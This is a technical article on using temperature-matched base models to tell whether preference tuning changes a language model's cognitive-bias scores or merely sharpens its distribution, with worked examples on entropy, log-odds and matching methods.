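# Temperature-matched base models as a control for the effect of preference tuning on cognitive biases

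## Base models, preference tuning and the measurement of cognitive bias

A temperature-matched base model is an experimental control for studies of whether training on human preferences gives language models cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a regular departure of judgement from what logic or consistent preference would require. Psychologists have documented many of them in people, and researchers now ask language models the same kinds of questions. These studies compare a base model, which its developers trained only to predict text, with a tuned model, which they made from it by further training. The tuned model may score higher on a bias test because the training changed which answers it favours. But tuned models are usually also less random than base models, and reduced randomness alone can change a bias score. Researchers therefore lower the base model's temperature, a sampling setting,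 to make it less random too before they compare the scores.

### From next-token prediction to a tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If "A" and "B" were the only tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, since only the differences between logits matter. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next.

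Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive high probability. This training does not reward answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as a page of quiz questions would. A tuned model replies that it is Paris.

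Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first training step after the base model. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now trains on instructions with example answers, and developers usually compute the loss only on the answers. They format each conversation with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the user's and the assistant's turns. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with contractor-written answers at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family that set the pattern for later recipes. The model can pick up regularities in those answers during SFT, before anyone compares answers for preference tuning.

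Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of answers rather than on example answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and raters rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score the quality of any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label their data and drew the comparisons from 33,000 prompts. They acknowledge that this fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values at large.

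Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

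Recent recipes include more than these stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Several kinds of training therefore contribute to the difference between a base model and the publicly released tuned model. Researchers can attribute a change to preference tuning only if the developers also published the intermediate versions, as they had for two of the models that Laubrock (2026) analyzed stage by stage in *Represented but misread*.

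### Temperature, log-odds, entropy and greedy choice

Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. Lowering T below 1 widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, while raising it above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, if "A" has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes the logits to 4 and 2, and the probability of "A" rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Squaring the two original probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them is called sharpening, and the power is 1/T.

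A choice between two answers is often easier to analyze using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 give log-odds of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is the difference between the two logits. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean that the second is more likely. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T.

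Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With two possible answers, entropy ranges from 0, when one answer is certain, to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when both are equally likely. The 0.73 to 0.27 split has an entropy of 0.58 nats, and so does a split of 0.27 to 0.73, because entropy does not depend on which answer has the larger share. Two models can therefore have equal entropy on a question and favour opposite answers.

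Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as T falls towards 0. In the example, greedy choice returns "A" every time. It would do the same if "A" had a probability of 0.51, so the output doesn't show how much more probable "A" is than the alternatives.

| Temperature | Log-odds of A over B | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
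| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Greedy choice | no finite value | 1 | 0 |

### How researchers test a model for cognitive bias

The tests come from the "heuristics and biases" tradition in psychology, which studies the mental shortcuts behind human judgement and the errors they lead to. Experimenters write a question in two versions. One is neutral, and the other adds or alters a feature that should not affect the answer but is known to sway people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, give a model every item both with and without this trigger, so that they always have a baseline response for comparison. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, explains that the difference between the two responses measures the model's susceptibility to an irrelevant feature, not whether either answer is right on its own.

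Three biases will recur. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted all of them from experiments on people.

The certainty effect is the tendency to give an outcome extra weight because it is certain. In the neutral version, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the bias-inducing version, it is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that people tend to choose the $4,000 gamble in the neutral version and the certain $3,000 in the bias-inducing one. Itzhak and colleagues judge the answers by expected value, which favours the $4,000 gamble in both versions ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000). This standard is stricter than necessary for the test, since a cautious person can reasonably take the certain $3,000. Switching between the versions is inconsistent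 because each chance in the neutral version is exactly a quarter of its counterpart in the other, and someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities has no reason to change their choice when all the probabilities shrink by the same factor.

The decoy effect is a change in people's choices caused by adding an option that nobody should want. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The shop then adds a decoy, a $440 phone with a rating of 50. It costs more than the $350 phone and is worse, though it still has a higher rating than the $130 phone. Adding it should not affect the choice, but human buyers tend to choose the $350 phone more often because it looks good beside the decoy. The $350 phone is the target in this test, meaning the option that a biased chooser would pick more often when the decoy is present. Experimenters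 can also choose a decoy that makes the cheaper phone look better, and Itzhak and colleagues score the two arrangements separately.

Belief bias is an error in reasoning rather than in choice. People judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether they believe its conclusion. The argument "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent things; therefore some diamonds are transparent things" sounds right but is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be something other than diamonds. The neutral version has the same form but uses invented words (all zint are thade, some thade are snaff things), so knowledge of the world cannot affect the judgment.

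The bias score is the rate at which a model gives the target answer in the bias-inducing version of a question minus the rate at which it gives that answer in the neutral version. If a model picks the target in 90% of the bias-inducing questions and 70% of the neutral ones, its score is 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction seen in people and a negative score means a shift the other way.

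Two details affect how to interpret the scores. For belief bias, Itzhak and colleagues take the correct verdict as the target and score the real-world arguments in which belief and logic agree, which are valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. A high score means that familiar content helped the model reach the correct verdict, and this is evidence of bias only because the model did worse when the arguments used invented words. In the decoy test, the number of options differs between versions. A model that ignored the descriptions and chose at random would pick the target half the time among two phones and a third of the time among three, so it would score −0.17 without any aversion to the target. A score of zero in that test therefore doesn't quite indicate indifference.

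Some tests ask for a position on a scale instead of a choice. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) give an example for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the bias-inducing prompt first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, divided by the length of the scale. If the average on an 11-point scale moves from 5 to 6.5, towards the anchor, the score is 1.5/10, or 0.15.

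A score also depends on how the researcher collects the answers. Kraishan draws ten answers to each version at temperature 1 and averages them. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and record greedy choices. These procedures would measure the same model's bias at different levels of randomness.

### Two explanations of a higher score

If a tuned model has a higher bias score than its base model, one explanation is that tuning changed which answers the model favours. Human raters are also subject to the certainty effect and related biases. If they gave higher ratings to answers that chose the sure $3,000, the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly, and the language model would have learned to favour them. Rater-bias transfer is the hypothesis that raters' cognitive biases pass into a model through preference data in this way. Favoured answers could also change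 for other reasons, such as the example answers used in SFT.

The other explanation is sharpening, meaning that tuning strengthened the preferences the model already had. The base model already gave somewhat more probability to the $3,000 when it was certain, and the tuned model gives it much more.

If the base model's log-odds for the sure $3,000 are 0.4 and the tuned model's are 1.2, sampling the base model at a temperature of one third would also give 1.2. This question alone therefore couldn't show whether tuning did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. If the base model's log-odds were −0.3, no temperature could bring them to 1.2, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so tuning must have changed the favoured answer. If tuning only sharpened the distribution, the same temperature would also have to account for the tuned model's answers to the neutral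 version.

This distinction is different from the one in an older question, posed by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, of whether tuning creates biases or surfaces those the model acquired in pretraining, the initial training on text. Sharpening would be an especially plain case of surfacing, since it requires no new behaviour. But a latent bias might also surface because the tuned model has learned to treat the prompt as a question to answer, a change that a lower temperature would not reproduce.

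The temperature-matched base model is the proposed test of the sharpening explanation. The researcher measures how random the tuned model's answers are, for instance by their entropy, lowers the base model's temperature until its answers are equally random, and then gives both models the same paired questions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes a precedent from research on mathematical reasoning, which instead raises the tuned model's temperature until its entropy roughly equals the base model's. On one set of competition problems, raising the tuned model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47.

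If the temperature-matched base model scores as high as the tuned model, sharpening is enough to explain the rise, and the score gives no reason to infer that the raters' biases transferred to the model. If the tuned model still scores higher, sharpening at the matched temperature does not fully explain the rise. The remaining difference could come from rater-bias transfer, the SFT examples or the chat template.

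## What a lower temperature does to a bias score, and how models are matched

A bias score is the difference between two probabilities, and lowering the temperature moves both of them. When a question has two permitted answers, the size of each move follows exactly from the rule that sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. The rule holds because the softmax formula gives answers with logits a and b probabilities proportional to exp(a/T) and exp(b/T), and the logarithm of their ratio is (a − b)/T. A target with probability p at T = 1 therefore has the probability

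p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

A researcher who has recorded a model's answer probabilities at T = 1 can use this formula to compute its bias score at any other temperature without running the model again.

Lowering the temperature multiplies the log-odds of every question by the same factor, but the bias score does not grow by that factor, because log-odds have no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. A target's probability changes a lot if it starts near 50% and hardly at all if it starts near 99%.

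### Three worked cases

A temperature of 0.25 multiplies all log-odds by four. Suppose a model gives the target answer a probability of 45% in the neutral version of a question and 55% in the bias-inducing version. The log-odds are −0.2 and 0.2, which become −0.8 and 0.8, and the probabilities become about 31% and 69%. The score rises from 10 percentage points to 38, although only the sampling temperature has changed.

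If the two probabilities are instead 70% and 90%, the lower temperature raises their log-odds from 0.85 and 2.20 to 3.39 and 8.79, and the probabilities rise to about 97% and 99.98%. The score falls from 20 points to 3. The trigger still has a large effect on the log-odds, but both probabilities are so close to 1 that they differ little.

Benchmarks average the shift over many questions, and changing the temperature can even reverse the sign of that average. For example, at T = 1 the trigger might raise the target from 50% to 60% on one question and lower it from 99% to 85% on another. These shifts of +10 and −14 points average −2. At T = 0.25, the first question goes from 50% to about 84% and the second from nearly 100% to 99.9%, so the average is about +17. The same model would appear to have a slight bias opposite to the human one at T = 1 and a clear human-like bias at T = 0.25.

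| Temperature | Score, in points, for 45% and 55% | Score for 70% and 90% | Average score for 50% to 60% and 99% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | −8 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 3 | 17 |
| Approaching 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Lowering the temperature can raise or reduce a bias score, depending on where the probabilities lie. For a trigger with a small effect, a slight fall in temperature raises the score if the target's probability is between about 18% and 82%, and reduces it outside that range. As the temperature approaches zero, each probability moves away from 50% toward 0% or 100%. The score therefore approaches zero if a question's two probabilities lie on the same side of 50%, even if it grows at first, and approaches 100 or −100 points if they lie on opposite sides.

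This makes changes in a benchmark average hard to predict without looking at the individual questions. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark for implicit social bias, reports that changing the temperature moved the tested models' scores considerably, but with no clear pattern across models. It tentatively suggests that temperature may have little influence on this kind of bias. The worked cases point to another possible explanation, which is that scores rose on some questions and fell on others, in proportions that differed between models. The scoring rule also muted the effect, because it took the most common of three sampled answers. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 70%, it wins such a vote 78% of the time, so the vote itself sharpens the distribution.

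Published bias tests use different temperatures. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases. They ran 20 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, another 24 only at 0.2, and one at 1.0, the lowest setting it supported. If an answer has a 60% probability against one alternative at temperature 1, it comes up 88% of the time at 0.2. They report the rate of biased answers instead of a difference between paired versions, but that rate also depends on temperature. Using the same setting for every model would not remove the problem, because one model's distribution at 0.2 can be much more spread out than another's.

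### What temperature cannot change

Dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. For an answer that consists of a single token, the ranking of the answers is therefore the same at every temperature, and so is the greedy choice. (For longer answers, sharpening each token in turn differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers, which the next section takes up.)

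Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, call the log-odds between two tokens their margin. Further training can expand, contract or invert a margin, whereas a lower temperature expands every margin by the same factor and inverts none. In a 4-billion-parameter base model, they tracked the margins between the model's ten most likely alternatives to the actual next token, and ordinary SFT inverted about 15% of them. SFT alone, before any preference tuning, can therefore reverse which of two tokens a model prefers, which no temperature can do. Many of these margins may have been close to zero, though, and a small change is enough to invert such margins.

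Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether a trained model was equivalent to the original at a lower temperature. They studied hyperfitting, in which a model trains on a small set of texts until its training loss is almost zero. Hyperfitting made the model far less random, reducing its average entropy per token from 2.08 nats to 0.86. Lowering the original's temperature to about 0.59 reduced its entropy to 0.88 nats, but the hyperfitted model still wrote more varied text. Its ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the original both before and after its temperature was lowered.

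That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The hyperfitted model and the unscaled original both generated text by greedy decoding, which a temperature change does not affect. If the temperature-scaled text was also greedy, the match could not have altered the result. The ranking data are more informative, because the hyperfitted model's top token differed from the original's at 43% of the steps, and sharpening alone would not have changed the top token at any step.

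When a question has two possible answers, changing the temperature also preserves the direction in which a trigger shifts the target's probability. A trigger that raises the target's log-odds still raises them after division by T, so the probability rises too. In the two questions above, temperature changed only the sizes of the shifts, but that was enough to reverse the sign of their average.

With three or more answers, this guarantee covers the log-odds between any two of them but not the target's own probability. In the decoy test, for example, suppose a model divides its choices equally between two phones, and adding the decoy changes the probabilities to 42% for the target phone, 38% for its competitor and 20% for the decoy. At T = 1 the score is −8 points, because the decoy has taken probability from both phones. At T = 0.25 the decoy's share drops to 3%, the target's rises to 58%,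 and the score is +8 points. The log-odds between the two phones favour the target at both temperatures.

Greedy scoring, which Huang and colleagues use, does not depend on temperature. If tuning only sharpened a base model's single-token answers, the two models would have identical greedy scores, so any difference between their scores rules out pure sharpening. But greedy scoring registers only the questions on which the trigger changes the top answer, so it counts a shift from 49% to 51% in full and ignores one from 55% to 95%. Two models can therefore have very different greedy scores because of tiny differences in their probabilities, or similar scores even though one responds far more strongly to the trigger.

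### Noise and preference in research on people

Statisticians who study human choices met the same difficulty decades earlier. Their standard model gives each option a utility, which depends on attributes such as price and travel time, and adds a random error. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the choice probabilities, with the scale of the errors in place of T. Researchers can then estimate only the ratio of utility to error scale from the choices. A traveller who takes the faster of two trains 73% of the time may care a little about speed and choose consistently, or care a lot and choose erratically.

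In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two groups of people despite this. The analyst fits one set of attribute weights to both groups but allows a common factor to multiply all the weights of one group. If separate weights for each group fit clearly better, the groups differ in more than their noise. The common factor corresponds to 1/T, so the procedure is in effect a temperature match followed by a test for remaining differences. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the stronger claim that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is a difference in scale, with all of a person's attribute weights multiplied by the same factor. Its model allows for differences in both taste and scale, and the paper compares it on ten data sets with models that allow for only one of them. Even when a model includes both, the data may not be enough to separate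 them. This is easier with language models, because researchers can often read the logits and can set the noise themselves.

A separate line of research asks whether noise can produce what looks like bias in the first place. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who estimates the probability of an event by counting remembered episodes in which it occurred. The person reasons correctly but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

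P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 18% for a true probability of 10% and 82% for a true probability of 90%. People's estimates tend to avoid the extremes in this way. The model also predicts that separate estimates for n mutually exclusive events will add up to (n − 1)d more, on average, than a single estimate of the chance that one of them happens, and people show this pattern too. Random variation can also put the estimate for "A and B" above the estimate for "A" alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

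Costello and Watts test the account by looking for quantities in which the noise should cancel. One is the estimate for A plus the estimate for B, minus the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". Under probability theory this equals zero, and in their experiments the average was close to zero even though the separate estimates were biased. An explanation based on mental shortcuts gives no reason to expect this cancellation. The account covers only certain judgements of probability, and they acknowledge that it does not cover many other biases.

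Misreading memories is only partly analogous to changing the temperature. Misreading shrinks the average difference between any two estimates by the same factor, 1 − 2d, so it cannot reverse the sign of an averaged bias score. Changing the temperature can reverse the sign, because it changes some differences much more than others. The method of looking for quantities that the noise does not affect still applies to temperature, where the greedy choice is one such quantity.

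### Finding the temperature that equalizes entropy

To match two models, a researcher needs a temperature T at which one has the same entropy as the other. Only one temperature works, because entropy always increases with T. Its rate of increase is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, divided by T³, which is positive unless all the logits are equal. Entropy averaged over many questions also increases with T, so there is only one matching temperature for a whole set of questions too.

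Repeated halving is enough to find the temperature at which the base model's entropy matches the tuned model's. Suppose the base model's probabilities for two answers are 73% and 27%, with an entropy of 0.58 nats, and the tuned model's are 90% and 10%, with an entropy of 0.33. The researcher starts with a temperature range of 0.1 to 1 and tries the midpoint, 0.55. The base model's entropy there is 0.41, which is too high, so the matching temperature is below 0.55. The next midpoint, 0.325, gives an entropy of 0.18, which is too low. After ten such steps, the remaining range is narrower than 0.001, and the matching temperature is about 0.453.

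Sometimes no temperature gives the base model the same entropy as the tuned model. If the base model's two most likely answers have exactly equal probability, they stay equal at every temperature, so its entropy on that question cannot fall below 0.69 nats. The researcher also has to choose whether to measure entropy over the permitted answers or over the whole vocabulary. Next-token entropy over the whole vocabulary includes any probability on text outside the permitted answers, which can differ greatly between a base and a tuned model because of formatting.

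The temperature should be set on different questions from the ones that measure the bias. Wang and colleagues used separate data for the two steps when they tested a new version of SFT, which gave better results in mathematics and programming than an earlier version but also produced a less random model. To find out whether the lower randomness explained the better results, they sharpened the earlier model by lowering its temperature to about 0.91, where its average entropy on 998 held-out texts equalled that of the new model. They then ran the benchmarks at that temperature. The earlier model's mathematics score rose from 49.6% to 52.0%, against 54.6% for the new model, and its programming score rose from 65.9% to 67.5%, against 69.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain is not a by-product of sharper output, although sharpening reproduced a little under half of it.

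Two distributions can have equal entropy and still differ. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a model's output became as varied as its training text at a temperature of about 1.9. But the output was of lower quality than that text by two measures, one of which was the probability an independent language model assigned to it, so the temperature had added the wrong kind of variety. This is not a problem in a bias test, because the comparison is meant to equalize randomness and leave the other differences in place.

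### One temperature for all questions or one for each

A single temperature for the whole test leaves the two models with different entropies on individual questions. Matching entropy separately on each question removes these differences, but it can also erase the effect under study. With two answers, entropy depends on the size of the log-odds, not their sign, so matching it gives the base model log-odds of the same size as the tuned model's. Wherever both models favour the same answer, their probabilities become identical, regardless of what tuning changed.

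Consider a base model that gives the target a probability of 55% in the neutral version of a question and 60% in the bias-inducing version. Tuning leaves the first figure at 55% but raises the second to 95%, so the bias score rises from 5 points to 40. Sharpening does not explain this increase, because tuning changed only the response to the trigger. But suppose the researcher matches the temperature separately for each version. The neutral version needs no adjustment, and the bias-inducing version needs a temperature of about 0.14. The base model then gives 55% and 95%, the same as the tuned model, and the researcher wrongly attributes the whole increase to sharpening.

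If both versions instead share one temperature, a value of about 0.18 gives the base model the same average entropy as the tuned model. The base model's probabilities become 75% and 90%, so its score is 15 points. That leaves 25 points that sharpening at the matched temperature cannot account for.

A compromise is to fit a temperature to the neutral version of each question and use it for both versions. This doesn't absorb the effect of the trigger, but it is fragile where the base model is nearly undecided. Raising a target's probability from 51% to 90% requires a temperature of about 0.02, which also raises 52% to 99%. Tiny differences between the two versions would dominate the score. A single temperature for the whole test is also closer to the sharpening hypothesis that one common factor explains all the tuned model's answers.

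*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) provides measurements of how much more closely a model can be fitted to human answers when each question has its own temperature. Jo compared a small model's answers with those of Americans on 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions, such as what priority the government should give to education spending, on a four-step scale from "a top priority" to "should not be done". The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance between the model and the public was 0.22 without temperature scaling. A single temperature, fitted to the human answers in a training portion of the questions, reduced it to 0.17, and a separate temperature for every question reduced it to 0.11.

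Fitting a temperature to each question thus removed half of the original distance without changing how the model ranked the answers. But each temperature was fitted to the same human answers that were used to evaluate it, and Jo notes that nobody would have those answers for new questions. For comparison, fine-tuning the model on the human answers gave a distance of 0.13 on questions it had not seen. The distance of 0.11 that remained after temperature fitting illustrates a limit of the method, since no temperature can correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order. The experiment measures agreement with human opinions, and its "base model" is Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which this report calls a tuned model. It therefore gives evidence about how flexible the two kinds of scaling are, but not about what preference tuning does.

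### Lowering one model's temperature or raising the other's

A researcher can equalize entropy by making the base model less random or the tuned model more random, but the choice affects the measured difference. In the example above, lowering the base model's temperature to 0.18 left the tuned model ahead by 25 points. Raising the tuned model's temperature to about 6.5 instead gives it probabilities of 51% and 61% and a score of 10 points, against the base model's 5, so the difference is only 5 points. Both comparisons use the same logits and equalize average entropy, but high temperatures push all probabilities toward 50% and compress every score. The size of a remaining difference can therefore be interpreted only alongside the temperature at which it was measured.

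The best-known matched comparison, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the second approach. It tested models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many, by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts in one case. A possible reason is that the trained models had become less random and kept repeating the same attempts.

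To test whether lower entropy explains the loss of coverage, the researchers kept the base model at T = 0.6 and, for each benchmark, set the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy. The trained model did slightly better than it had at 0.6 but still did worse than the base model. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but does not fully explain it. A bias study would use the same reasoning, with a bias score in place of the number of problems solved. The researchers had a practical reason to keep the base model at a low temperature, since its output became less coherent and its results worse above T = 1, while the trained model's results were fairly stable across the settings they tried.

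Raising a tuned model's temperature can prevent it from finishing long written answers. At T = 2, all the models tested in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) failed to complete their responses in most cases. A strong preference can also persist at high temperatures. In an experiment described in *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o was asked for a random digit in 1,000 separate conversations. At T = 0 it always gave its most likely answer, 7, and at T = 1.5 it still did so about 40% of the time. For bias tests with written answers, lowering the base model's temperature is usually safer because it keeps the text coherent. If the answer is one token and the researcher can read the logits, it is easy to compute the result both ways, and reporting both shows how much the result depends on which model's temperature is changed.

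### Fitting the temperature by likelihood

Instead of equalizing entropy, a researcher can use the maximum-likelihood temperature, at which the base model best predicts the tuned model's answers. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the expected surprisal of a model's own samples. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which fits temperatures to detect companies that secretly substitute cheaper models, states that at the maximum-likelihood temperature, the observed text has the same total surprisal as the model's own samples would be expected to have. In a bias test, the tuned model's answers are then, on average, exactly as surprising under the base model as the base model's own answers would be.

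Entropy matching and maximum-likelihood fitting give the same temperature if tuning only sharpened the base model's distribution, but different temperatures if the two models favour different answers. Suppose the base model gives its preferred answer 60% probability on each of four two-option questions, and the tuned model gives that same answer 90% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. The tuned model's entropy is the same on all four, and the base model needs a temperature of 0.18 to match it. This method ignores which answer becomes more likely. The maximum-likelihood temperature is higher, at 0.48, because lowering it further would make the base model put too much probability on an answer to the fourth question that the tuned model rarely gives.

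Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tried to correct the overconfidence of tuned models by using the base models, whose confidence tends to be more accurate, as the reference. They raised the tuned model's temperature until its probabilities were as close as possible to the base model's. On a two-answer question where the models favour different answers, the best temperature is infinite. Raising the temperature moves the probability of the tuned model's favourite towards 50% but never below it, so an even split is the closest the tuned model can come to the base model. Luo and colleagues state the result for any number k of answers, on the condition that the base model gives the tuned model's favourite a probability below 1/k. With three or more answers that condition is not quite sufficient, since the fit also depends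 on how the models treat the remaining answers. In practice, though, they did find that questions on which the models disagreed drove the fitted temperature far too high.

They solved this by fitting the temperature only to questions on which both models have the same top answer. For one tuned model, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than a temperature fitted using the correct answers. *SupportCal* (2026) argues that excluding every disagreement is too coarse. It keeps those questions but weights each one, partly by how much support the base model gives the tuned model's answer. This makes sense for near-ties, where a move from 49% to 51% changes the top answer but hardly changes the distribution.

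A bias study can leave out the questions on which tuning changed the favoured answer when it sets the temperature, but not when it computes the score. Sharpening cannot explain those changes, so leaving the questions out of the score would bias the study toward the sharpening hypothesis.

For single-token answers, a researcher can also avoid choosing a matching rule by computing the base model's bias score at every temperature and finding the maximum. In the example where tuning raised the score from 5 points to 40, the base model's score peaks at about 15 points, near T = 0.19, and falls on either side. No temperature brings it near 40, so the conclusion that tuning did more than sharpen holds under any method of matching. If the peak had been above 40, the answer would have depended on whether, at the temperature that produces a score of 40, the base model's entropy and its answers to the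 neutral questions were also similar to the tuned model's.

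## When preference tuning is equivalent to a lower temperature

Under the sharpening hypothesis, preference tuning acts like lowering the base model's temperature. We can work out exactly when this is correct for an idealized form of training. RLHF and DPO both maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. This divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's tuned probability divided by its starting probability, and it is zero when the two models are identical.

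If the starting model is the base model and training reaches the best possible value of the objective, the tuned model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. To see why, write the objective as the average of r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p_base(y)] over the answers of a candidate model p. This equals −β times the average of ln[p(y) / (p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β))], which is, apart from a constant, −β times the KL divergence between p and the distribution above. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when p is that distribution.

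Taking the ratio of two answers' probabilities removes the rescaling. The result, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to analyze what such training aims at, is

tuned log-odds = base log-odds + (difference in reward)/β

Suppose a base model chooses the sure $3,000 over the gamble 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41. If the reward for the sure payment is 0.1 higher than for the gamble and β is 0.1, the tuned model's log-odds are 1.41, so it chooses the sure payment 80% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises that to 92%.

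The penalty weight β divides the reward but leaves the base model's log-odds unchanged, so weakening the penalty is not equivalent to lowering the temperature. If the two answers earn the same reward, the tuned model keeps the base model's 60 to 40 split at any value of β. This kind of training sharpens a distribution only if the reward depends on the probability the base model assigns to each answer.

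### Rewards for typical text

Suppose the reward is a times the logarithm of the base model's probability, with a above zero, so that the most probable answers earn the most. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals p_base(y) raised to the power a/β, and the tuned probability is proportional to

p_base(y)^(1 + a/β)

This is the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + a/β and renormalized, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model at a temperature of T = β/(β + a). If a and β are both 0.1, tuning squares the base probabilities before renormalizing, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5.

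Raters may prefer text that has high probability under a base model, even though they never see the probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. In their model, the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model. Tuning then sharpens the base distribution and shifts it towards better answers. Among answers of equal quality, tuning only sharpens the distribution.

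Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured the probability that two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, assigned to each answer. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM (standard error 0.07 for both). Increasing the difference in typicality by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.42 to 1.47 that raters found the more typical answer more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

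Zhang and colleagues also drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference data sets and compared the probabilities of the two answers under five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about human taste because the two answers in a pair were not matched for correctness, so the more typical answers may simply have been better. The preferences in one data set, UltraFeedback, also came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

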